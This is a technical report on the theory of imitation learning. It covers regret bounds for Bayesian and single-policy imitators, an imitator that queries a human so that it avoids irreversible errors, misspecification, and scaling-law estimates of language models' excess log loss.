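A Bayesian imitator that gives the two policies equal weight has a KL divergence of 0.0007 nats, again at either length. On the side road it loses at most ln 2 nats in total, because a few left turns shift nearly all its weight away from the rival. In general, if the human is one of |Π| equally weighted candidates, the Bayesian imitator's average regret is at most ln|Π|/N per episode, which does not depend on H. So the factor of H comes from committing to one policy and measuring the result in KL divergence, and averaging over policies removes it.

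### Shared parameters

All of these results assume that what the imitator learns at one step also applies at others. A transformer satisfies this assumption because it uses the same weights at every position. If the policy instead had separate parameters for each step, demonstrations of step 1 would reveal nothing about step 2, and the number of parameters would be kH instead of k.

In the example with k = 100 and H = 10,000, the imitator would need 76 million episodes instead of 7,600, which is H times as many (own calculation). Foster and colleagues find the same factor for deterministic demonstrators. If every step can earn a point, their bound on the lost score grows linearly with H for a policy class of fixed size that shares parameters across steps, and quadratically for a class that shares none. The quadratic rate is the best possible for lookup-table policies that can change at every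 step.

Another approach, used by the well-known algorithm DAgger, is to let the learner act and ask the human what they would have done in each situation it reaches. In classes without shared parameters, this can reduce the loss if the human could recover from a single mistake with little further loss. For classes with shared parameters, Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies in which no method, interactive or not, beats a loss proportional to H/N. Interaction can still help in particular problems, such as a two-step task that Foster and colleagues describe. The first action is very hard to imitate, but the second can correct any mistake, so a learner that practises the correction needs only a few episodes.

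### The 2024 experiments on episode length

The network-copying experiments of Foster and colleagues test these predictions. In each, the imitator had the same design as the demonstrator and started from random weights.

The walking task was Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure sets six joint controls from 17 measurements. The demonstrator was a small network with two layers of 64 units, trained by reinforcement learning for 500,000 steps. The Atari game was BeamRider, a shooting game with nine actions, played from screen images. Its demonstrator was an existing trained agent. The episode length H ranged from 50 to 500 in both tasks. The loss of score did not noticeably grow with H in either task, and in BeamRider it fell slightly, perhaps because longer episodes contain more examples.

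A tenfold range of H is enough to rule out a loss that grows in proportion to H, but not one that grows logarithmically. For k = 100 and 500 episodes, the smooth bound rises by 32 percent between H = 50 and H = 500 (own calculation), and other differences between runs could easily hide an increase of that size.

In the bracket task, where the loss did grow with H, the demonstrator and imitator were both small versions of GPT-2 with six layers. A string of three kinds of brackets scored 1 if valid and 0 otherwise. To check whether longer strings needed a more complex demonstrator, the researchers multiplied the sizes of its weight matrices as a rough measure of complexity. This measure also grew with H. In a driving game with obstacles, both the loss and the measure grew only mildly. These results fit their explanation, although two tasks and an indirect measure can't establish it. Sharing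 parameters removes the explicit factor of H, but the bound can still depend on H through k if longer episodes make the task harder.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for Walker2d. The demonstrator always played one exact real-valued action, while an imitator that samples from a continuous distribution has probability zero of picking exactly that action. The squared Hellinger distance between their action distributions is therefore 2, the maximum, however well the imitator walks (own derivation). The good scores probably depend on the task's tolerance for small errors.

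### Rounding continuous actions

Rounding each action to one of finitely many values makes the log loss meaningful again. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, extend the log-loss analysis to this case. They work with finite policy classes, where the class can serve as its own cover. For a random demonstrator whose score can rise by up to one point per step, the expected loss of score is at most, up to constants,

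$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\eta)}{N}}+H^2 r ,$$

where r is the average distance between an action and its rounded value. More episodes shrink the first term and leave the second unchanged.

The second term arises because the environment's probabilities no longer cancel when actions are rounded. In the record, the human's exact steering angle moved the car and determined what came next, but when the imitator drives, the rounded angle does. A small log loss on the record guarantees little about this slightly different process unless small errors die out. Cao and Xie therefore assume that the effect of a disturbed action fades exponentially over time, and that the policy's action probabilities change only gradually as the situation changes.

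With H = 1,000 and constants ignored, r must be about 0.000001 to keep the rounding term to one point (own calculation). The paper also proposes learning a model of the environment, running the policy inside it from the real starting position, then executing the resulting actions in the real world. This reduces the term to Hr, so r = 0.001 would be enough, but the developer has to learn both the environment and the human. The paper proves that a broad class of offline methods cannot in general do better than Hr, even with unlimited data.

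The rounding method matters as much as its average error. Evenly spaced bins limit the error for every action. A learned set of representative actions may have a tiny average error on the human's behaviour and still lead the imitator into situations the human never visits. Cao and Xie construct a case where the imitator loses a constant fraction of the maximum score this way, however small the average error is.

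### One demonstration that never restarts

A sales representative who offends a real client cannot restart the relationship, as Cohen and colleagues point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. We could divide one long demonstration into N blocks of H steps, and the same bound on average regret per block would hold, but the next block may not resemble the earlier ones. If the human has prior weight w, the Bayesian imitator's total regret never exceeds −ln w, so the remaining regret tends to zero. We can't tell from the bound how long this will take, because the human might do something revealing for the first time after ten years (own derivation).

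The imitator of Cohen and colleagues deals with this through its requests for help. The method works on a countable set of candidates that includes the human, and each step has three parts:

- The imitator ranks the candidates by posterior weight and keeps a top set. A candidate qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
- For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set assigns to it.
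- These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the human to choose the action, and it updates the weights only on the human's choices.

The two candidates from the earlier example pick A with probability 0.8 and 0.5. While both are in the top set, the imitator picks A with probability 0.5, picks B with probability 0.2, and asks the human with probability 0.3. If the human matches the first candidate and α is 0.001, the second drops out after about 36 answers, or roughly 120 steps. From then on the imitator acts without asking the human (own calculation).

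The probability that the human's true policy ever drops out of the top set is at most α/w, or 0.2 percent in the example. As long as it stays in, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would when it acts on its own, so an action the human never takes has probability zero, whether the imitator or the human is choosing. The imitator therefore causes a never-event with probability at most α/w over its entire lifetime (own derivation). After a million demonstrated steps, the ordinary Bayesian imitator in the earlier example made its irreversible mistake in half of the million-step runs.

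The protection is weaker for events that the human causes rarely. If the imitator asks for help with probability θ, an action's total probability can be up to 1 + θ times what it would be under the human. In the example, B has probability 0.26 instead of 0.2, which is exactly 1.3 times as much. These factors multiply over time, so the guarantee depends on how quickly the questions die out. Cohen and colleagues prove that

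$$\mathbb E\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\;\le\;|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. The right-hand side is finite, so questions must become rarer, though they may never stop entirely. The authors' limit on unlikely events follows from this. It does go to zero as an event's probability under the human goes to zero, but extremely slowly.

These bounds are very loose. In the two-candidate example, the right-hand side is 120 billion, so the resulting limit on the number of questions is uninformative until the imitator has run for 120 billion steps (own calculation). In practice, about 36 questions are enough.

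The paper's simulation also did much better than the bounds. An imitator learned to copy a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate policies and α set to 10^−14. A client would quit once the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three in eight steps, so the imitator handled about 96 percent of requests alone (own calculation).

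The main theoretical weakness is the dependence on the human's prior weight, w. Because α has to be smaller than w, the bound on questions grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. If w is e^-200, the ordinary Bayesian imitator's regret is at most 200 nats, but the bound on questions is more than e^800. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the human act alone at first, so that w has grown before the imitator takes over. If each step ruled out half of the remaining weight, about 290 steps would be enough (own calculation). But candidates that behave like the human until much later would keep their weight during this period.

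### If only a neighbourhood has prior mass

The guarantees above require the human's exact policy to have positive prior weight. Cohen and colleagues do not analyse approximate matches, though they consider it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best approximation rarely does. The rest of this analysis is original to this report.

We can treat a neighbourhood of the human as one candidate, whose prediction is the weighted average of its members' predictions. This candidate's prior weight is the neighbourhood's prior mass, e^(−c(ε)), which is positive even under a continuous prior. The neighbourhood has to be the worst-case kind, because the imitator may reach rare situations more often than the human does. The combined candidate is then within ε of the human after every history, because KL divergence is convex.

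While this candidate remains in the top set, the imitator has at most an ε chance per step of taking an action the human would never take. The bound on the probability of such an action over t steps is therefore about tε instead of zero. Keeping this bound within K requires ε ≤ K/t, the same rule as for an episode of t steps. A demonstration that never restarts has no final t, so no fixed positive radius is small enough.

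The combined candidate may also drop out. Each answer from the human can lower its log weight, relative to that of the human's true policy, by up to ε nats on average. If α is a thousandth of the candidate's prior weight, it starts with a margin of 6.9 nats. With a radius of 0.01, it could lose that margin after about 690 answers. A candidate that replaces it must fit the human's answers better, but could still be dangerous in situations where the human has given no answers.

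Approximate candidates can even make the imitator stop querying the human too early. Suppose the human picks A half the time, and the only candidates pick it with probability 0.4 and 0.6. Both are 0.020 nats per step from the human, so neither has a lasting advantage. With equal prior weights and α = 0.001, the imitator queries the human at one step in five. After about 320 answers, chance alone will typically have pushed one candidate out of the top set. With no disagreement left in the top set, the imitator never queries again and so receives no more evidence. It will pick A too often or too rarely forever, adding about 20,000 nats of excess log loss per million steps.

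A narrower neighbourhood reduces these errors but has less prior mass. In a smooth model with k = 100, halving the radius adds 35 nats to the prior cost, and so at most 35 nats to the ordinary regret bound. Nobody has shown that the bound on questions holds for approximate candidates. If it did, halving the radius would multiply that bound by about e^139, because it scales as 1/w⁴.

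## Find out whether the radius can shrink at all

When a human picks action A half the time and the only candidates pick it with probability 0.4 and 0.6, no candidate ever comes closer than 0.020 nats per step. A longer demonstration doesn't help. Statisticians call this misspecification: no candidate equals the demonstrator or comes arbitrarily close to it. The smallest attainable radius measures how bad it is:

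$$\varepsilon_{\min}=\inf_\theta \tfrac1n D(\theta),$$

the average per-step KL divergence between the demonstrator and the closest candidate.

A neighbourhood with a radius below ε_min is empty, so its prior term is infinite, and any other radius gives a linear term of at least nε_min. Over N episodes of H steps, the two-term bound per episode is therefore at least Hε_min, however large N is. With ε_min = 0.001 and H = 100,000, that is 100 nats per episode, a thousand times the budget of 0.1. The radius-free bound has the same floor, because every D(θ) in its exponent is at least nε_min (own derivation).

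For candidates that adapt during an episode, ε_min can fall as H grows, so the product Hε_min is the number to watch.

A learning curve is weak evidence about ε_min, because a loss that has levelled off can still fall later. The imitator whose class contained a rough copy and an exact copy of the human levelled off at 0.01 nats per step for 99 million steps and then improved. The human's randomness also adds an unknown amount to every imitator's log loss. If a richer class reaches a lower average loss on the same human, the difference is a lower limit on ε_min for the poorer class (own derivation), but an upper limit requires knowing how random the human is.

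### A mixture can beat every policy in it

Suppose a shop assistant is in a brisk or a relaxed mood each day, with equal probability, and nobody records which. At every step, she picks A with probability 0.8 on brisk days and 0.2 on relaxed days. The imitator has one candidate for each mood, with equal weights. Over a day of 1,000 steps, each candidate diverges from the assistant by 415 nats, because it models the wrong mood on half of the days. The two-term and radius-free bounds are both 415 nats. The imitator's regret is exactly zero, because the average of the two candidates is the assistant's own distribution over days (own calculation).

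The imitator's distribution Q is always an average of candidates, so the regret can't fall below the divergence between the demonstrator and the closest such average. This lower limit can be far below nε_min (own derivation). The bound doesn't reflect the difference because of the convexity step in its derivation.

In this example the advantage lasts only a day if each candidate keeps its mood permanently. Over 365 days with a new mood each morning, the regret is about 145,000 nats, because the imitator keeps following whichever mood has been more common so far. If we added a third candidate that redraws its mood every morning and gave all three equal weight, the regret for the whole year would be at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats (own calculation).

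With the candidates at 0.4 and 0.6, the regret comes close to the floor in long episodes. Q never gives a sequence more probability than the candidate that fits it best in hindsight, so mixing helps only when different candidates fit different sequences. Here the gain from mixing grows as √n, while the floor grows as n. The regret is about 1 nat at 100 steps, where the bound is 2, and 20,250 nats at a million steps, where the bound is 20,411 (own calculation).

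### Regret against the best available policy

The regret so far compares the imitator with the human. We can instead compare it with the closest candidate, by subtracting nε_min. The earlier limit of −ln w on how far a single candidate can beat the mixture holds for any data source, inside the class or outside. For a continuous prior, write ζ for the part of the radius above ε_min. Then

$$R_n-n\varepsilon_{\min}\;\le\;\min_{\zeta}\big[-\ln w(A_{\varepsilon_{\min}+\zeta})+n\zeta\big].$$

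If the divergence is nearly quadratic around the closest candidate, the best ζ is k/(2n), and the earlier formulas for smooth models apply with ζ in place of ε (own derivation). The table uses k = 100, H = 100,000 and ε_min = 0.001, and omits the constant b (own calculation).

| Episodes | Bound against the best policy (nats per episode) | Bound against the human (nats per episode) |
|---|---|---|
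| 100 | 6.6 | 106.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.089 | 100.089 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0011 | 100.0011 |

After 10,000 episodes the imitator has learned nearly everything it can within this class. But the limit on accidents depends on the last column, and at 100 nats that limit is indistinguishable from 100 percent. A small regret against the best policy is reassuring only if we have another reason to trust that policy.

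### A class that no prior can combine

For a finite or countable class, the regret against any given candidate stays bounded as n grows. Ryabko (2016) shows in *Things Bayes can't do* that for an uncountable class, the regret against the best candidate can grow in proportion to n under every prior, although another predictor keeps it sublinear.

The construction starts with a biased coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. The class contains one candidate for each sequence in which the frequency of 1s converges to 1/3 at a suitable rate. Each candidate predicts like the coin as long as the data match its sequence, and after the first mismatch it predicts a third symbol, 2, with certainty. The data are one of these sequences, fixed in advance, so the source is deterministic and is not in the class.

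The best candidate for the actual sequence loses about 0.637 nats per step, which is the entropy of the coin, and the coin does as well on these data. To cover every other source too, Ryabko averages the coin with two fallback predictors, which adds at most ln 3 nats to the total loss on these sequences.

A Bayesian mixture gives the first n symbols a probability equal to the coin's probability times the prior weight of all candidates whose sequences begin that way. The prior is spread over about e^(0.637n) typical beginnings, so on average over the sequences, the prior weight adds at least 0.637 nats per step to the coin's own loss of 0.637. The total is therefore at least 1.273 nats per step, compared with 1.099 for guessing uniformly among the three symbols (own calculation).

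Our two-term bound gives the same total, so it is tight here. Only candidates that share the first n symbols have finite divergence, so the smallest useful radius is 0.637, and the prior term adds another 0.637n (own calculation). The regret against the best candidate therefore equals the whole prior term.

Ryabko argues that the problem extends beyond Bayesian methods to other ways of combining predictors, such as choosing the shortest description or weighting experts by past success. Each candidate already gives its own sequence so little probability that there is no room for a further penalty. Any real network has finitely many settings, so its regret against the best setting is bounded. That bound can be billions of nats, though, and until the dataset is large relative to it, a finite class can behave like Ryabko's (own remark).

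*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* proves that for any class, some mixture of countably many of its members attains the lowest worst-case average loss that any predictor can achieve. This does not contradict the negative example, because Ryabko's theorem assumes that the data come from a member of the class, and in the example they come from outside it.

If we replace the candidates with the fixed sequences, the theorem applies. Each new candidate has infinite log loss on every sequence but its own. Yet if the prior draws sequences by tossing the coin, the mixture is the coin again, and the loss falls to 0.637 nats per step, the lowest possible in the worst case. An intermediate result covers sources that are outside the class but that some candidate predicts with an average error going to zero. If any predictor succeeds on all such sources, some mixture does too, so the failure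 requires an ε_min that stays above zero.

Ryabko concludes that a modeller should choose a class large enough to contain the real process, even if no predictor can then bring the worst-case error to zero. The modeller can represent the parts of the process that nobody understands as arbitrary sequences, with a uniform distribution over them. The theorem concerns only the long-run average, and Ryabko leaves open whether a mixture can also match the best speed of convergence, so the result is not enough for a developer who has to keep total regret per episode under a limit.

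### When training picks one policy

Developers who fit a single network have a related problem. With the demonstrator in the class, Foster and colleagues' bound on the squared Hellinger distance over episodes shrinks as 1/N. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when the demonstrator is outside it. They look for guarantees of the form

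$$D_{\text{Hel}}^2(P,\hat P)\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_{\text{Hel}}^2(P,P_\pi)+\text{an error that vanishes as }N\to\infty,$$

and ask how small the factor C can be. If C grows with H, a class may contain a good policy that training fails to find.

That can happen (own calculation) in the earlier side-road example, where episodes have 1,000 steps. Policy X is the rival that gives each left turn on the side road a probability of 0.01. Policy Y has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a forbidden action at every step of every episode.

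| Policy | KL divergence per episode (nats) | Squared Hellinger distance | Episodes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.6 | 0.002 | 0.1% |
| Y | 1.0 | 0.79 | 63% |

With unlimited data, minimising log loss selects Y, because X's rare but total failure gives it a large KL divergence. A Bayesian imitator with equal prior weights favours X until the first side road appears, then usually moves almost all its weight to Y. The extra data therefore makes it more dangerous on ordinary roads.

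Suppose no candidate ever gives an action less than 1/W of the human's probability for it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest log loss then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − η and up to a constant,

$$D_{\text{Hel}}^2(P,\hat P)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\eta)+\ln W\,\ln(1/\eta)}{N}+\frac{H\ln W}{\eta}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_{\text{Hel}}^2(P,P_\pi).$$

The factor of H is unavoidable. In some classes, the best policy has a squared distance of at most d, but log loss selects one whose squared distance is at least of order Hd, capped at a constant, even with unlimited data. The factor 1/η is also unavoidable for plain log loss at this rate in N. If W is infinite, C can be infinite.

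With H = 100,000 and W = 100, H ln W is about 460,000. No squared distance exceeds 2, so even without the factor 1/η, and ignoring constants, the guarantee is informative only if the best policy's squared distance is below about 2/460,000, or 0.000004 (own calculation).

The table lists the improvements they consider.

| Method | Factor C, up to constants | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest log loss | (H ln W)/η | a finite W |
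| Log loss on separate parts of the record, then a robust comparison of the results | H ln W | a finite W and little extra computation |
| Log loss with smoothed candidates | (H ln(HN))/η | the demonstrator's exact action probabilities |
| ρ-estimator | constant | a search that is impractical for large classes |
| ρ-estimator on blocks of K steps | H/K | two possible actions, a linear model, and time and data that grow exponentially with K |

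The smoothing method mixes each candidate with the demonstrator's own policy, so it requires the demonstrator's exact action probabilities. A developer has these when copying a large model into a smaller one, but not when the demonstrator is a human.

The ρ-estimator, which Yannick Baraud and colleagues developed, compares two policies by a score that is based on the ratio of the probabilities they give to a whole episode and always lies between −1 and 1. The estimator selects the policy whose worst comparison with any rival is least bad. In the example, one side-road episode counts about 4,600 nats against X in log loss but at most 1 in this score, so the ρ-estimator selects X (own calculation). The estimator is hard to compute because the search is a minimum over policies of a maximum over rivals, and each score involves a product of H ratios.

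Two lower bounds limit what practical methods can do. The first covers any method that chooses the policy one step at a time, in a class that shares no parameters between steps. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that such a method can have a factor proportional to H on the best policy's squared distance, even if it knows the demonstrator's policy exactly up to the current step. In their construction, however, that squared distance is 2^(−H). At H = 100, multiplying it by 100 gives less than 10^(−27) (own calculation), so the theorem constrains the factor without showing that the error is large. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a stronger construction.

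The second bound concerns computing time for linear models of the next token, in which the log-odds are a weighted sum of known features. If learning parities from noisy examples is hard, as is standard to assume in cryptography, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of exp((ln H)^(1−c)) for any fixed c > 0. This rules out a constant factor and any power of ln H, but leaves open a factor such as √H. The method with blocks of K steps divides the factor by K and runs in polynomial time when K is fixed. With K = H^(1/3) and bounded weights, the factor is H^(2/3), but the running time is roughly exponential in H^(2/3).

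### The same problem measured in KL divergence

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, measure both sides of the guarantee by the KL divergence between distributions over whole sequences and find no growth in the factor. Suppose all steps share one policy from a finite list Π₀, and the log ratio between the human's probability and a candidate's is at most G at every step. For any κ > 0, they prove that the policy with the lowest log loss satisfies, with probability at least 1 − η,

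$$D(P\|\hat P)\;\lesssim\;(1+\kappa)\min_{\pi}D(P\|P_\pi)+\frac{(1+\kappa)^2}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{(HG+1)\ln(|\Pi_0|/\eta)}{N}.$$

If the policy can change freely from step to step, H|Π₀| replaces |Π₀| inside the logarithm. The result is stated up to an absolute constant, so 1 + κ is not the exact factor, but the factor doesn't depend on H.

They also prove that the factor cannot be exactly one if the bound must hold with high probability and have a remainder that shrinks as 1/N. For any learner that outputs a policy in the class, there is a problem where, with a fixed positive probability, the divergence exceeds the best available by at least cH/√N, for some constant c > 0.

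The two sets of theorems are consistent. Minimising log loss selects the policy that is best in KL divergence, and the factor of H appears when we judge that policy by Hellinger distance. Let π_K be the best policy in KL divergence and π_Hel the best in Hellinger distance. With unlimited data,

$$D_{\text{Hel}}^2(P,P_{\pi_K})\le D(P\|P_{\pi_K})\le D(P\|P_{\pi_{\text{Hel}}})\le(2+H\ln W)\,D_{\text{Hel}}^2(P,P_{\pi_{\text{Hel}}}).$$

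The last step uses Yang and Barron's inequality, which Rohatgi and colleagues quote. KL divergence is at most (2 + log V) times the squared Hellinger distance, where V is the largest probability ratio. Over H steps, V can reach W^H (own derivation).

Xu and colleagues call the growth in the factor an artifact of the metric. That describes the factor fairly, but changing the metric doesn't change what the selected policy does. In the side-road example, Y is the best policy in KL divergence, so the factor is one, yet Y takes a forbidden action in 63 percent of episodes.

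A constant factor also multiplies a quantity that grows with H. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the smallest divergence over a whole episode is Hε_min, and Xu and colleagues note that the best policy's error typically rises with H. If ε_min = 0.001 and H = 100,000, that divergence is 100 nats, and a factor of one doesn't reduce it. Xu and colleagues prefer KL divergence partly because it puts the dependence on H into the estimation error, which more data can reduce, but more data can't reduce Hε_min.

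Their lower bound on the estimation error needs a correction and a qualification. As printed, the bound is proportional to HG² ln|Π|/N for a class Π with separate policies at each step. The proof has |Π₀|, the number of policies for a single step, in place of |Π|. Since ln|Π| = H ln|Π₀|, the printed version would grow as H² and eventually exceed the paper's upper bound.

Xu and colleagues argue that the same growth with H persists for shared policies because the human's policy may be outside the shared class. Their argument bounds the total divergence, which includes the best policy's own error, so it doesn't show that the excess over the best policy must grow. The conclusion is still right for a learner that must commit to one policy, as the side-road example showed for a record with no side road.

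A Bayesian imitator that carries its posterior through each episode avoids this factor of H. For |Π₀| equally weighted policies,

$$\frac{R_{NH}}{N}\;\le\;\min_\pi D(P\|P_\pi)+\frac{\ln|\Pi_0|}{N},$$

whether or not the human is in the class. The factor is exactly one, the second term doesn't involve H, and the log ratios can be unbounded (own derivation). None of this contradicts the lower bounds. They concern learners that output a policy in the class, and the imitator's average of policies usually isn't in it. The inequality also holds in expectation instead of with high probability. The Bayesian learner that Xu and colleagues analyse is a different one, with separate weights for each step that it updates only between episodes.

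### What might keep a human outside the class

Rohatgi and colleagues list several sources of misspecification: a demonstrator who has information the learner lacks, a policy that ignores history but is trained to copy one that uses it, and a model too small for what it has to represent. The examples below apply these to people and are this report's own.

Randomness alone is not on the list, because a candidate that picks A with probability 0.8 perfectly imitates a human who does the same.

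Fatigue causes trouble when the candidates can't represent how behaviour changes over time. Suppose a human's chance of a slip rises steadily from zero to 0.002 over an episode of 100,000 steps, and every candidate has a constant chance. The best constant is 0.001, which gives an ε_min of 0.00019 nats per step, or 19 nats per episode. A candidate that takes the time since the start as an input could match the human exactly.

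The human's long memory adds to the candidates' log loss when it reaches back further than their window. Suppose a client states 100 independent yes-or-no preferences at the start, and the human applies each once, long after the statement has left the window. Each preference adds ln 2 nats, for a total of 69 nats, so ε_min is 0.0007 in an episode of 100,000 steps. If the human applied the same preference repeatedly, a candidate could infer it from the recent actions, and the added loss would be much smaller.

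People also change their habits abruptly. Ryabko considers sources that follow one simple habit at a time and switch at arbitrary moments, with a frequency of at most α. No predictor brings the average error on all such sources to zero. Ryabko gives the lowest achievable worst-case error as α(1 − ½ log₂ α) bits per step, which is 0.030 nats for α = 0.01. This figure is too low, because it includes the error from learning each new habit but omits the error from not knowing when the switch happens. If the habits are "always A" and "always B", uncertainty about the timing alone adds 0.056 nats per step for the same α.

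That penalty assumes that the human's policy fixes the switching times in advance. If we instead treat the timing as random, a candidate that switches at random with the same frequency matches the human exactly, and ε_min is zero. A developer therefore has to decide whether to treat the demonstrator's switching times as fixed or random before estimating ε_min.

The same choice arises with private information. Suppose a driver brakes exactly when a siren sounds, which happens at 1 percent of steps, independently each time, and the recording has no sound. The best policy that can't hear the siren brakes at random 1 percent of the time. It loses 0.056 nats per step, or 5,600 nats over 100,000 steps, relative to the driver who hears the siren, but has no regret relative to the driver as the recording shows her.

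An imitator can have zero regret of the second kind and still drive dangerously. This one keeps driving 99 percent of the time when a siren sounds, which the human never does. The limit on accidents doesn't apply because the event depends on sound, which the recording leaves out. Adding a microphone to the recording equipment would help the imitator, but more demonstrations without sound would not.

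## Check the numbers for a trained network

Most deployed networks keep their parameters fixed while they act. If such a network samples each token from its own predictions, its episode regret K is exactly H times its gap, the average excess log loss per token on human text (own derivation). Measuring the gap tests the linear term directly. The prior term instead describes how much demonstration a Bayesian imitator would need to become that good.

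### The gap per token

The gap is the network's log loss minus the entropy of the human's next token given the context, an identity that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states for any model. The log loss is easy to measure on text the network hasn't seen. Nobody can compute the entropy of a human's next word, so researchers usually estimate it by training many networks and fitting a curve to their losses:

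$$L(d,n)=E+\frac{A}{d^{\,a}}+\frac{B}{n^{\,b}} .$$

Here d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training tokens. The form comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues. The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Like the Chinchilla study, *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) interprets E as the entropy of natural text. If so, the other two terms add up to the gap between the model's loss and that entropy.

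*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) includes fits with a floor E of 1.857 for Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a language model. The Cosmopedia fit has A = 4,250 and a = 0.471. The table uses these values and assumes unlimited training data, so it omits the third term and understates the gap (own calculation, taking the losses to be in nats).

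| Parameters | Gap (nats per token) | K for 1,000 tokens | K for 100,000 tokens | K for 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.245 | 245 | 24,500 | 245,000 |
| 10 billion | 0.083 | 83 | 8,300 | 83,000 |
| 100 billion | 0.028 | 28 | 2,800 | 28,000 |

A budget of 0.1 nats is far below every entry. In this fit, reducing the gap tenfold takes 133 times as many parameters, so meeting the budget for 1,000 tokens would take about 16 quadrillion parameters (own calculation). The curve can't be trusted that far out, but it shows how slowly the gap closes.

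### Why the entropy is an extrapolation

No network reaches the floor, so E is always a guess about where the loss curve would level off. For Wikipedia, two sets of training runs with different designs gave A values of 4.26 million and 239. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists the choice of irreducible loss (E) among the main uncertainties in its extrapolations.

The estimated loss floor depends as much on the formula as on the data. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the Chinchilla formula gives a substantial floor for program code, while a rival formula called Farseer, fitted to the same runs, gives one close to zero. The paper favours the lower floor partly because most long passages occur only once in a dataset, so what follows them looks fully determined. That argument is weak for our purpose, because the writer of a passage that occurs once might well have continued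 it differently (own remark).

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving E out badly distorts the fitted exponents, and that the two-variable Chinchilla formula fits poorly and has no theoretical basis. Even its better fits, which vary only the number of parameters, have an average squared error of 0.00019, or a typical error of about 0.014 nats per token. Over 100,000 tokens, that is 1,400 nats (own calculation). However, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, find that the Chinchilla study's main results hold despite sizable errors in its parameter counts. This is reassuring for choosing how large a network to train, which doesn't require knowing E to six decimal places.

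A fitted floor also depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), averaging many networks that differed only in their random seed led to a lower limiting loss than making one network ever larger, so the single network's limit was above the entropy.

Direct studies of text don't settle the value either. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English and estimated the limiting entropy at 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter, or 2.0 to 3.3 nats per token at 4.79 characters per token (own calculation). Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same data fit a limit of zero, as *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) recounts.

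The figure of 4.79 comes from *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025), which tested how well four language models predict web text, Wikipedia and poetry. On web text, the log loss kept falling as the models saw more of the preceding text, with no sign of levelling off by about 10,000 characters. On poetry, it did seem to level off. For an episode of H tokens, we need the human's total entropy over those tokens rather than the limit for endless text, but estimating it still requires a model that uses all of the earlier text as well as the human does.

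### Limits on the gap that need no entropy

A better predictor gives a lower bound on a network's gap, just as a richer class gives one on the smallest attainable radius. If the better predictor's log loss is 0.003 nats per token lower on the same text, the network's K is at least 300 nats over 100,000 tokens (own calculation).

The better predictor can be the same network with a longer context. Lufkin and colleagues measure a model's loss on short spans from long documents as they give it more of the preceding text. They find that doubling the context from C to 2C lowers the loss by an amount proportional to C^(−η). If this law held at every length, the total gain from extending the context beyond C would be the gain from the next doubling divided by 1 − 2^(−η). Exponents they quote from earlier work imply an η between 0.24 and 0.43, so the total would be about 4 to 6.5 times the gain from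 the next doubling (own calculation). A doubling that saves 0.003 nats would then suggest a gap of at least 0.012 nats.

A useful upper limit on the gap still requires the entropy, unless we can read the demonstrator's probabilities, as when a developer trains a small network to copy a large one. The gap is then the average log ratio of the two networks' probabilities. Measuring a gap of 0.000001 to within 10 percent would take about 200 million tokens, if the errors are small and independent. For a human demonstrator, even if we knew the entropy exactly, measuring the average loss to within 0.000001 would take 9 trillion tokens if the loss had a standard deviation of 3 nats across tokens (own calculation).

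### How much prior mass a trained network has

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose estimate how likely random initialisation was to produce a network that behaves like a given trained one. They count a network as similar if its KL divergence from the trained network, averaged over held-out inputs, is at most 0.01 nats. For language models, this threshold is per token. They note that a threshold of 10 nats corresponds to a perplexity above 20,000, where perplexity is e raised to the log loss per token.

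The method draws a random direction in parameter space and uses a binary search to find how far from the trained network the average divergence reaches the threshold. It adds up the initialisation's probability along that line, then repeats this for many directions and averages the results. It counts only networks that a straight line from the trained network can reach without crossing the threshold, so it misses equivalent networks elsewhere, such as those with reordered units.

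For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the neighbourhood's estimated prior probability is one in 10^360,000,000. This adds 829 million nats to the log-loss bound, or about 27 per parameter. The added term falls below 0.1 nats per episode only after 8.3 billion episodes (own calculation). A bound based on this neighbourhood alone can't fall below the loss from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens until the demonstration is at least 77 million tokens long (own calculation).

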